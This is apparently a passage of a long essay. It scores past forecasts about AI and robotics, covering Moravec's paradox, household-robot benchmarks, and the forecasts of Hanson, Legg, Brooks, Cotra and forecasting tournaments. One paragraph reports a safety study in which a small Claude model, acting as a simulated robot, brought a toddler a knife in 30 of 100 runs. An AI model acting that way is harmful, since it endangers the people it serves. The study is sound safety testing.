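Wozniak soon sounded less certain. In *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, Vizard (2007) described him as enthusiastic about robots that September. According to Assembly Magazine, he later challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. In June 2015 he expected machines to become smarter than people, but not for "hundreds of years" (Fortune, 2015). That forecast also can't be judged yet, but the past two years of AI research have made it look far too cautious.

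In 2007 Wozniak concluded that a robot could never make coffee, because nobody could program one to do it and it would have to learn by watching people. Charcoal Design called this a "huge logical leap", because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess without learning anything for itself, and programmers only had to understand a task well enough to write it down. For kitchen work, Wozniak was closer to the truth about how robots would learn, but wrong to think this made the task impossible. Today's most capable household robots learn largely from human demonstrations, usually given by a person who guides the robot's arms by remote control.

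## How far physical skills lagged behind mental ones, and who expected it

Wozniak's "never" was unusual, because most people who forecast household and factory robots expected them too early. The table compares these forecasts with those about other skills. It counts each milestone in the 2016 survey as one forecast and also includes forecasts from individuals, companies and roadmaps. It leaves out Brundage's one-year forecasts, claims too vague to score, and one vision milestone that is hard to date. Where a claim got separate verdicts on capability and deployment, the table uses the one on capability.

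| Skill | Right | Too soon | Too late | Open | Median timing ratio, 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | About 0.8 (12 milestones) |
| Vision | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | About 0.6 (2 milestones) |
| Games | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | At least 0.9 (7 milestones) |
| Coding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | At most 1.0 (2 milestones) |
| Driving | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | No milestone. Company deadlines: 1.25 for a first paid service, at least 2.3 for a car that drives anywhere |
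| Handling objects | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | At least 1.6 (2 milestones) |

The last column uses the combined even-odds estimates from Grace and colleagues. Most of the language tasks count as achieved in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Levermore had judged both coding tasks done a month earlier, so the coding ratio is an upper limit. Another scorer would probably change a few of the verdicts.

Of the forecasts with a verdict, 5 of the 6 about handling objects and 10 of the 14 about driving were too soon, against 10 of the 36 about the other four skills. Eleven of those 36 were too late, but none of the 20 about driving or handling were. (Wozniak's claim counts as open here. Read literally, it would be the one exception.)

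Part of this difference comes from who made the forecasts. Carmakers set most of the driving deadlines, while academics answered most of the language questions. Enthusiasts were also too early about language. Kurzweil, Hammond and the Todai Robot project made all five of the language forecasts judged "too soon". Taken by itself, the survey gives a fairer comparison, because the same researchers judged both kinds of task in the same two months. Its median ratio is about 0.8 for language and at least 1.6 for handling objects. The second figure comes from only two tasks, laundry and LEGO, and the LEGO forecast could still count as right if a robot succeeds by the spring of 2027.

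The researchers expected physical skills to come before mental ones, the reverse of what happened. Their even-odds estimates were 5.6 years for folding laundry and 8.4 for assembling LEGO, but 9.6 for writing a good history essay and 33.8 for matching the best students in the Putnam competition.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

Roboticists had a well-known reason to expect physical skills to lag behind mental ones. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

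Moravec had seen this gap himself. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The usual explanation is that evolution made complicated skills like climbing, catching and carrying feel effortless because our ancestors needed them to survive, while hardly any of them needed algebra.

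The paradox ranks tasks but gives no dates. Moravec based his own dates on an argument about hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating in the 1970s that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, which an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might provide in ten years, but no such effort came. By the mid-1980s his estimate was ten trillion, in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it became 100 trillion, in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. His forecast of affordable computing power was good, since graphics cards at roughly that price could already do 100 trillion low-precision operations a second by 2023. But robots connected to far bigger computers still can't clean a kitchen, so a lack of computing power turned out not to be what held them back.

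Moravec's ranking has held up only in part. He named perception and mobility as the hard skills, but programs matched people at labelling photographs in 2015, years before they could write a decent essay, and robots can now outrun the fastest people. The paradox now applies mostly to manual skills, along with some kinds of spatial judgement.

If anything, the paradox also suggested that progress in language would be slow. Small children learn to talk without lessons, and people have been talking for far longer than they have been doing algebra, so by the evolutionary argument conversation should be one of the hard skills. Autor's argument about skills that people can't explain implied the same, since it covered persuasive writing. Someone who accepted either argument would have been right to doubt robot cleaners but would probably have been surprised by ChatGPT.

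### Krugman's 2011 column

The economist Paul Krugman came closest to predicting both that mental skills would advance and that physical ones would lag. In a *New York Times* column in March 2011, he wrote that computers might soon take over much well-paid white-collar work, but that "robot janitors are a long way off". History of Information's *Krugman Discusses the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Automation on Jobs* reprints the passage. Language Log's *Intellectual automation* traces the idea to a 1996 essay that Krugman wrote as if in 2096, when machines that process routine information have replaced almost all traditional office workers.

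"Soon" and "a long way off" are too vague to score for timing, but the order was right, and few others predicted it. Fifteen years later, language models do a large share of some office jobs, but no robot can do a janitor's whole round.

Krugman's reasoning was less successful. Like Levy and Murnane, he thought computers could take over jobs that follow explicit rules, such as legal research and medical diagnosis. Language models came to do office work without any such rules. He also thought that jobs that don't follow explicit rules would tend to grow, and he included truck drivers and janitors among them. Driverless taxis have made that part of his argument look weak. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027, a prediction that is still unresolved.

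### Running improved quickly and handling objects did not

Not all physical skills fell behind. The survey's forecast for a running robot was right, as the Beijing half-marathon showed. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), the engineer Wai-keung Fung reports that the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in 2026, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But Fung says that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job of washing, drying and folding clothes.

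The same contrast appears when one program controls a robot's whole body. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put leading language models in charge of a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

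The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had perfect scores for playing a toy piano, setting an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. So "handling objects" may also be too broad, since the models did well with some rigid objects but very badly with cloth and crowded racks.

### Why hands fell behind

Many roboticists blame the lag on a shortage of training data, since there is very little online about how people move their hands. According to The Conversation, the Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. Even if each recording lasted a minute, the collection would add up to less than two years of continuous movement.

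Two experiments support this explanation. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) compares two models trained on the same household tasks. The model that had already learned from a large collection of robot data succeeded in 52% of trials on average. The other, a standard model of images and text, never succeeded and got 9% of the way through the tasks on average. In September 2026 the robot company Figure reported a similar comparison in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives success rates of 56% for the full model and 9% for one trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

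Both companies' businesses depend on data collection paying off, and each built its own weak version for comparison, so there is reason for some caution about the exact numbers. The differences are still too large to dismiss.

Another explanation is that touching things is difficult in itself. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Simulated practice also carries over to the real world better for movement than for gripping, so walking robots can practise cheaply on a computer and robot hands mostly can't. The difficulty of contact therefore partly causes the data shortage. Contact forces can't be the whole problem, though, because running robots cope with their feet hitting the ground several times a second.

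*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) separates deciding what to do from doing it. In a simulation of 42 tasks, a language model chose which object to move and where to put it. When the object moved as instructed without a robot arm, the model succeeded 76.2% of the time. When the model had to use the arm through standard control software, it succeeded 22.5% of the time. So about 70% of the failures with the arm came from carrying out the plan, and the rest from the plan itself. Better control software, called Auriga, raised the success rate to 59.2%. This suggests that the trouble lay more in how the model used the arm than in the arm's mechanics.

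Hardware sets some limits. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool. Cameras can partly replace touch sensors, though. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that a robot with a wrist camera can judge force from how far a knife presses into a slice of bread.

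Mistakes are also more serious in the physical world, because a broken glass can't be deleted like a chatbot's bad answer. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then as simulated robots. The models were nearly always safe in text, but as a robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to expose failures, so real rates would be lower, but a robot with these results would be too unsafe to sell.

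The consequences of errors and the price of robots both explain slow deployment better than they explain slow progress in the laboratory. A robot that folds a shirt badly in a laboratory harms no one, and the survey covered only what was possible in a laboratory. On price, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

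Lack of investment is the weakest explanation for the lag. Carmakers and technology companies spent heavily on self-driving cars and still missed their deadlines. Household robots are now getting money too. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year, paying people to film themselves doing chores. If robots improve quickly as a result, it will be hard to tell whether the obstacle had been money or data, because the money is buying data.

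The data shortage looks like the most important cause, because it would also explain the exceptions. Machines improved quickly at language, for which text was plentiful, and at running, which can be practised in simulation.

### Pratt's surge in robotics

Gill Pratt had just finished running a robotics contest for the American military research agency DARPA when he wrote *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015). He compared the state of robotics to the period about half a billion years ago when animals rapidly became much more varied. He based his forecast partly on fast improvements in computing, data storage and communications. He also expected robots to share what they learned over the internet, known as cloud robotics, and to use deep learning to apply their experience to new situations.

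Pratt set no deadline for the surge and thought it very difficult to predict when it would come, or whether it would come at all, so the forecast can't be scored on timing. The causes Pratt listed can still be checked. Most were hardware trends, and they continued for a decade without leading to a useful general-purpose robot in people's homes.

Pratt's predictions about learning have been more accurate. He expected robots to learn from people, from simulated practice and from each other, and today's best robots do all three to some extent. Learning from each other has proved the hardest. Fung explains that a skill can't be installed on another robot like an app, because a fixed arm can reach across a table without moving its base, while a humanoid has to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling over.

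### Holson's household challenges

Videos of robots are poor evidence on whether the gap is closing. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. A list of tasks that someone else has published in advance is harder to game. Holson published such a list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, in September 2025 because he thought robot sports showed little about how well robots could do chores. It has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. The tasks include folding an inside-out T-shirt, using a dog-poop bag and unlocking a door with a key.

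Holson expected robots to manage some bronze tasks within a month or two, and the hardest tasks in a year to 18 months. Progress was faster than he expected, which was unusual for a forecast about robot hands. By December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, winning gold in three events and silver in the other two.

The 52% success rate is less impressive, although the robots got 72% of the way through the tasks on average. They had also trained on each task, and Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling unfamiliar objects and rooms seems to take about ten times as much data.

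Robots score lower when tested in unfamiliar scenes. In the BEHAVIOR contest, teams had 1,200 hours of recordings to train robots for simulated housework. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of the tasks in scenes it had not seen. Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes is much higher, but it covers only a few chores that the company chose.

General-purpose models are also getting better at controlling robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine of them on real robot arms. In one task, the five stronger models succeeded in at least 70% of trials and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. The paper finds that none is yet precise or efficient enough to be reliable, but they are improving rapidly. If they keep improving, robots will benefit from money companies spend on language models for other reasons.

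Long-run progress has been much slower. Anthropic estimates that in each of the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do the year before. At that pace, robots in 2060 would still be unable to do half of the physical work they can't do today. Holson now expects faster progress. Before the challenge, he thought home robots were at least 15 years away, but he now thinks they are at least six years away.

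## Which ways of reasoning did best

Most of the predictors described so far gave a date without explaining how they reached it. The 2016 survey collected years and probabilities but no reasons, and carmakers announced their deadlines as plans. Only 36 claims include reasoning that fits one of the five styles: hardware arguments, trend extrapolation, appeals to complexity, reference classes and task analysis. Four of these come from broad arguments about human-level AI that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, Robin Hanson, and Shane Legg made between 2009 and 2012.

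### Different arguments about the same skill

The fairest comparison is between predictions about the same skill, because a way of reasoning that people used mostly for robots would look worse than one they used mostly for games. Go is the best case. Hsu and the Slashdot user asparagus argued from computing power in 2007, and both were right that programs would challenge the champions within ten years. Levy and another Slashdot user, eklitzke, thought the game was too subtle for that, and both predicted dates that were too late.

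All four verdicts depend on one technical surprise, though, the revival of neural networks in 2012. Armstrong and colleagues suggest checking a forecasting model by asking whether it would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. If nobody had revived neural networks in 2012, and Go programs had kept to their slow pace of 2012 to 2016, they would have caught up with top professionals in about 2028. Levy's date of 2035 would then have been right, with a timing ratio of about 0.8, and Hsu's forecast of ten years would have been too soon, with a ratio of about 2.

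In language and vision, Kurzweil's hardware argument produced three correct predictions for 2010 and two that were too early. Karpathy extrapolated a curve that had flattened for labelling small photographs, and Fortner did the same for speech recognition. Neural networks ended both plateaus within two years. Brundage extrapolated rising Atari scores one year ahead and was right three times. Flat curves are riskier to extrapolate than they look, because they may reflect only the limits of one method.

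Appeals to complexity have held up better for driving and household robots. Leonard's doubts about driverless taxis in Manhattan, the engineers' view that a fully autonomous car would take decades, and the strict reading of Wozniak's claim about coffee have not been refuted after 11 to 19 years. The hardware arguments would probably have done worst on home robots, but none of them set a date for a useful one, so their record looks better than it otherwise would.

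### The five styles compared

| Style | Claims | Right | Too soon | Too late | Open | Unscorable | Median timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware argument | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | About 1.1 |
| Appeal to complexity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | At most 0.6 (two claims) |
| Trend extrapolation | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | None |
| Task analysis | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Reference class | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |

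The medians leave out claims that are still open. The median for hardware claims could end up anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3, depending on how the three open ones turn out.

Hardware arguments have the best record here, but Kurzweil made 7 of the 12 predictions. Trend extrapolation's three successes are even less impressive, because all three were Brundage's predictions about the same set of games, and two gave overlapping ranges for the same score. Appeals to complexity have no successes, partly because people usually use them to predict "not for decades" or "never", and such predictions take a long time to come true.

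Anyone who classifies these claims today also knows how they turned out. Hsu argued from the history of computer chess as well as from hardware, so another person could reasonably credit his success to reference classes. Templeton's forecast about self-driving cars counts as task analysis only because he distinguished driving almost everywhere from driving in some places. Without that forecast, task analysis would have no successes.

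Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check anyone's calibration. They also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they treat this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method provides. But people who answer surveys also read about the markets and the models, so the three methods are probably less independent than they appear.

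### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. It was an answer to Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to transform the world by about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps:

- Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
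- The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
- Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, and science advances irregularly.
- Copying a brain takes more than a good scan, because the copyist also has to know how the parts behave.
- AI research is far from building an equivalent, and it is not improving exponentially.

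Several of these steps rely on what Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They argued that the more scientists learn about the mind, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their comparison with a bird, in which a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight because we would also need to know how everything works together. They allowed that a rare, unexpected insight could speed up progress.

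Allen and Greaves's prediction that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045 is still open, but we can already check some steps in their argument. Neuroscientists still have no detailed account of how the brain produces thought, so Allen and Greaves have been right about that so far. They were much less accurate about AI built from scratch. One of their examples was a medical program that contained many facts about the body but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Language models easily answer questions like that, and nobody had to develop a theory of cognition before building them.

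Cannon (2011) raised this objection the same month in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was right in principle but, like Kurzweil, expected the models to come from brain scanning. The optimists and pessimists of 2011 therefore disagreed mainly about how fast neuroscience would progress, and the largest advances in AI since then have hardly depended on neuroscience.

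Allen and Greaves argued that progress was slow and that there was far to go. AI Impacts objects that nobody can get a date from this without measuring both the rate of progress and how much remains to be done. The same objection applies to most appeals to complexity.

### Hanson's share of the distance

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, describes returning in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI and asking how far the field had come in twenty years. The demonstration that most impressed him was of a system that wrote sentences about short videos, and human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true. He guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans roughly agreed.

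If a field covers a share *f* of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 20 ÷ *f* − 20 years. That is another 180 years if the share is 10%, or 380 years if it is 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Hanson's argument uses a field's own past as the reference class. It could also count as trend extrapolation, though from only two points, both recalled from memory. Hanson did guard against one bias by asking about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that researchers could not pick only the areas that had gone well.

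Hanson went on asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, and the formula turns them into dates:

| Subfield | Expert and year | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
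| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Grasping with robot hands | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | After 3990 |

The experts did not forecast these dates themselves, and Kautz, Legault and Dollar all said that their fields had recently sped up. Machines could do most of the language tasks in the 2016 survey by 2023, so the dates for language already look far too late. But the order is right, with language first, robotics in general later and robot hands last. The respondents to the 2016 survey, who gave dates directly, got this order backwards. Experts seem to have known how fast their own fields were moving, even though the method produced very inaccurate dates.

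The mistake is assuming a steady pace. If a field's pace doubles every five years, in twenty years it does 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of work, or 15 in all. If that is 10% of the work needed, the total is 150 units and 135 remain. The next three five-year periods add 16, 32 and 64 units, and the field finishes early in the fourth. The remaining work therefore takes about 16 years, compared with the 180 years predicted by assuming a steady pace.

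The 2016 survey put Hanson's question to a larger group. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates the answers in the same way:

| Who answered | Implied median date |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field (69 people) | 2044 |

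Two-thirds of the survey's respondents said that progress was accelerating. Veterans averaged over slow years as well as fast ones, so their estimates of the rate of progress were lower than those of newcomers, who had seen mostly fast years. For language at least, the fast years were a better guide to later progress.

The formula also gives every subfield equal weight. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may instead expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI. Progress since then fits that expectation better, because language models have taken over translation, question answering and summarising, which used to be separate specialities. Hanson's "at least a century" now looks far too cautious, though only the arrival of human-level AI could settle it before 2112.

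### Legg's estimate of 2028

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had predicted since the turn of the century that roughly human-level AI would arrive in about 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he gave a probability distribution for the date, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance of it falling between 2018 and 2036.

The post begins with a chart of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, which Legg extended to about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The 2020 forecast was good. The fastest machine that year reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸ on the standard test, and another passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022, for a timing ratio of about 1.2. The 2030 forecast will probably fail, since the record in late 2025 was below 2 × 10¹⁸.

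But Legg wrote that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms," and did not think hardware would decide the date. He expected to get hints from neuroscience, which had already shown that the brain learns from rewards in much the way some programs do. He also guessed that within ten years neural networks and similar methods would be powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AI system. His argument was therefore only partly about hardware, and the part about algorithms has held up better than the chart's second forecast.

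At the end of 2011, Legg added a nearer-term prediction: an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Even if Gato counts despite not processing sound, the forecast was slightly too soon, with a ratio of at least 1.3.

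It is too early to judge Legg's estimate of 2028. A reader, Carl Shulman, objected at the time that anyone 90% sure of such a narrow range needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed, and named the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who did. Legg replied that the few people who followed both AI and neuroscience had similar estimates, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Another reader had published an estimate of the same year. People who study the same charts and papers tend to reach the same date, so their agreement adds little evidence that the date is right. In a later interview, Legg pushed his date for a 90% chance out to 2050.

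How well Legg's 2009 forecast did may depend on how AGI is defined. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg still gives even odds for 2028, but for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like invent scientific theories, three to six years later. If full AGI arrived between 2031 and 2034, the ratio of the actual wait to the one he predicted in 2009 would be about 1.2 to 1.3, still very good for a forecast made so far ahead.

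### Brooks's "no earlier than" list

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, most in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to review them every year until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gives his verdicts up to the summer of 2026. The last column below rates the predictions on the usual scale, and these ratings sometimes differ from his verdicts.

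| Event | Brooks's date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up point | Not before 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 | Too late (ratio about 0.5) |
| Laboratory robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside a front door | Not before 2025 | No convincing demonstration by mid-2026 | Right |
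| Laboratory robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps | Not before 2026 | None by the start of 2026 | Right |
| The next big thing "beyond deep learning" | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, which are a form of deep learning | Disputed |
| Chatbots in use that keep long-term context and don't repeat themselves | 2025 | ChatGPT began remembering details between chats in 2024 | Right |

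Brooks made good predictions about robots and about how slowly companies deploy new products. Drawing on more than forty years in the field, he argues that research, hype and deployment move at very different speeds and that people confuse them. One of his companies has sold 55 million cleaning robots, so he knows the messy conditions robots face in homes.

The wording of Brooks's list helps him, because a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. If robots never learn to deliver parcels, his prediction about them will still count as correct. But his predictions were risky when he made them, because many companies were then promising self-driving cars within three years.

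Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction about a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose any pick-up point. He doesn't concede it, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help. But he agreed to count services with remote help when he judged the prediction about 50 cities. By that standard, Waymo's service in San Francisco should count too, and it arrived eight years before the earliest date he predicted.

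Brooks's record on language is mixed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. He had said that the next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key idea. The paper that introduced the design behind today's language models had appeared in June 2017. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models, and he had expected something to replace deep learning, not extend it. He was harsh on himself about chatbots, marking that prediction as too optimistic because language models don't keep updating what they know, though the original wording required only long-term context.

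### One big idea or many

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock analysed tens of thousands of forecasts that 284 experts had made about politics and economics over some twenty years. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The experts with one big idea did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat both groups.

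Luu's study of Kurzweil and other futurists found much the same pattern. Recent AI fits that pattern less well. One big idea, that neural networks keep improving with more data and computing power, turned out to be largely correct, and people who distrust big ideas were slow to accept it.

The best evidence for this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what then happened:

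| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible score. Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did, so their caution about AI was not part of a general habit of expecting slow progress.

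Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even the median forecast, which was far better than a typical individual's, did not beat the trend rule. However, many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so this result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

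In a survey about the year 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and expecting rapid progress, forecast scores on five tests. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
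| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were off partly because some people judged how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so forecasting one year well is weak evidence that someone is right about the longer run.

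Extending the trend would have underestimated revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The best later estimate of the starting figure is $6.4 billion, which would have tripled to $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

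In the spring of 2026, AI came close to a year-end forecast within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

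Trend forecasts like this one depend heavily on METR. Costa found that 52 of 71 measurements in a sample of the public record came from METR's time-horizon work. Of the 62 systems in the sample, only seven had both a METR horizon and a published estimate of the computing power used to train them. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, most of these trends will be wrong in the same way.

The most careful recent hardware argument is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain, and then when developers could afford it. Cotra's median date for such a system was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was right about the importance of computing power and close on how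 much companies would spend, but badly underestimated how quickly better algorithms would make each calculation more useful. Cotra expected an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

Developers' effective computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 implied by Cotra's figures. At the faster rate, a trillionfold increase takes under 12 years instead of about 22. Cotra's estimate of progress in algorithms had come mainly from one paper, which measured how much less computing power newer programs needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner. That was an easy target by 2019, and later research found much faster gains on harder tasks. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least attention.

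It is too early to say, as Astral Codex Ten does, that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that Cotra's conclusion was about twenty years too late. Experts in the institute's spring survey gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost, and superforecasters gave 2047. But the error in Cotra's growth rate is already clear, and because Cotra treated that rate as a fixed number, the error affects the whole range of dates as well as the median. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.
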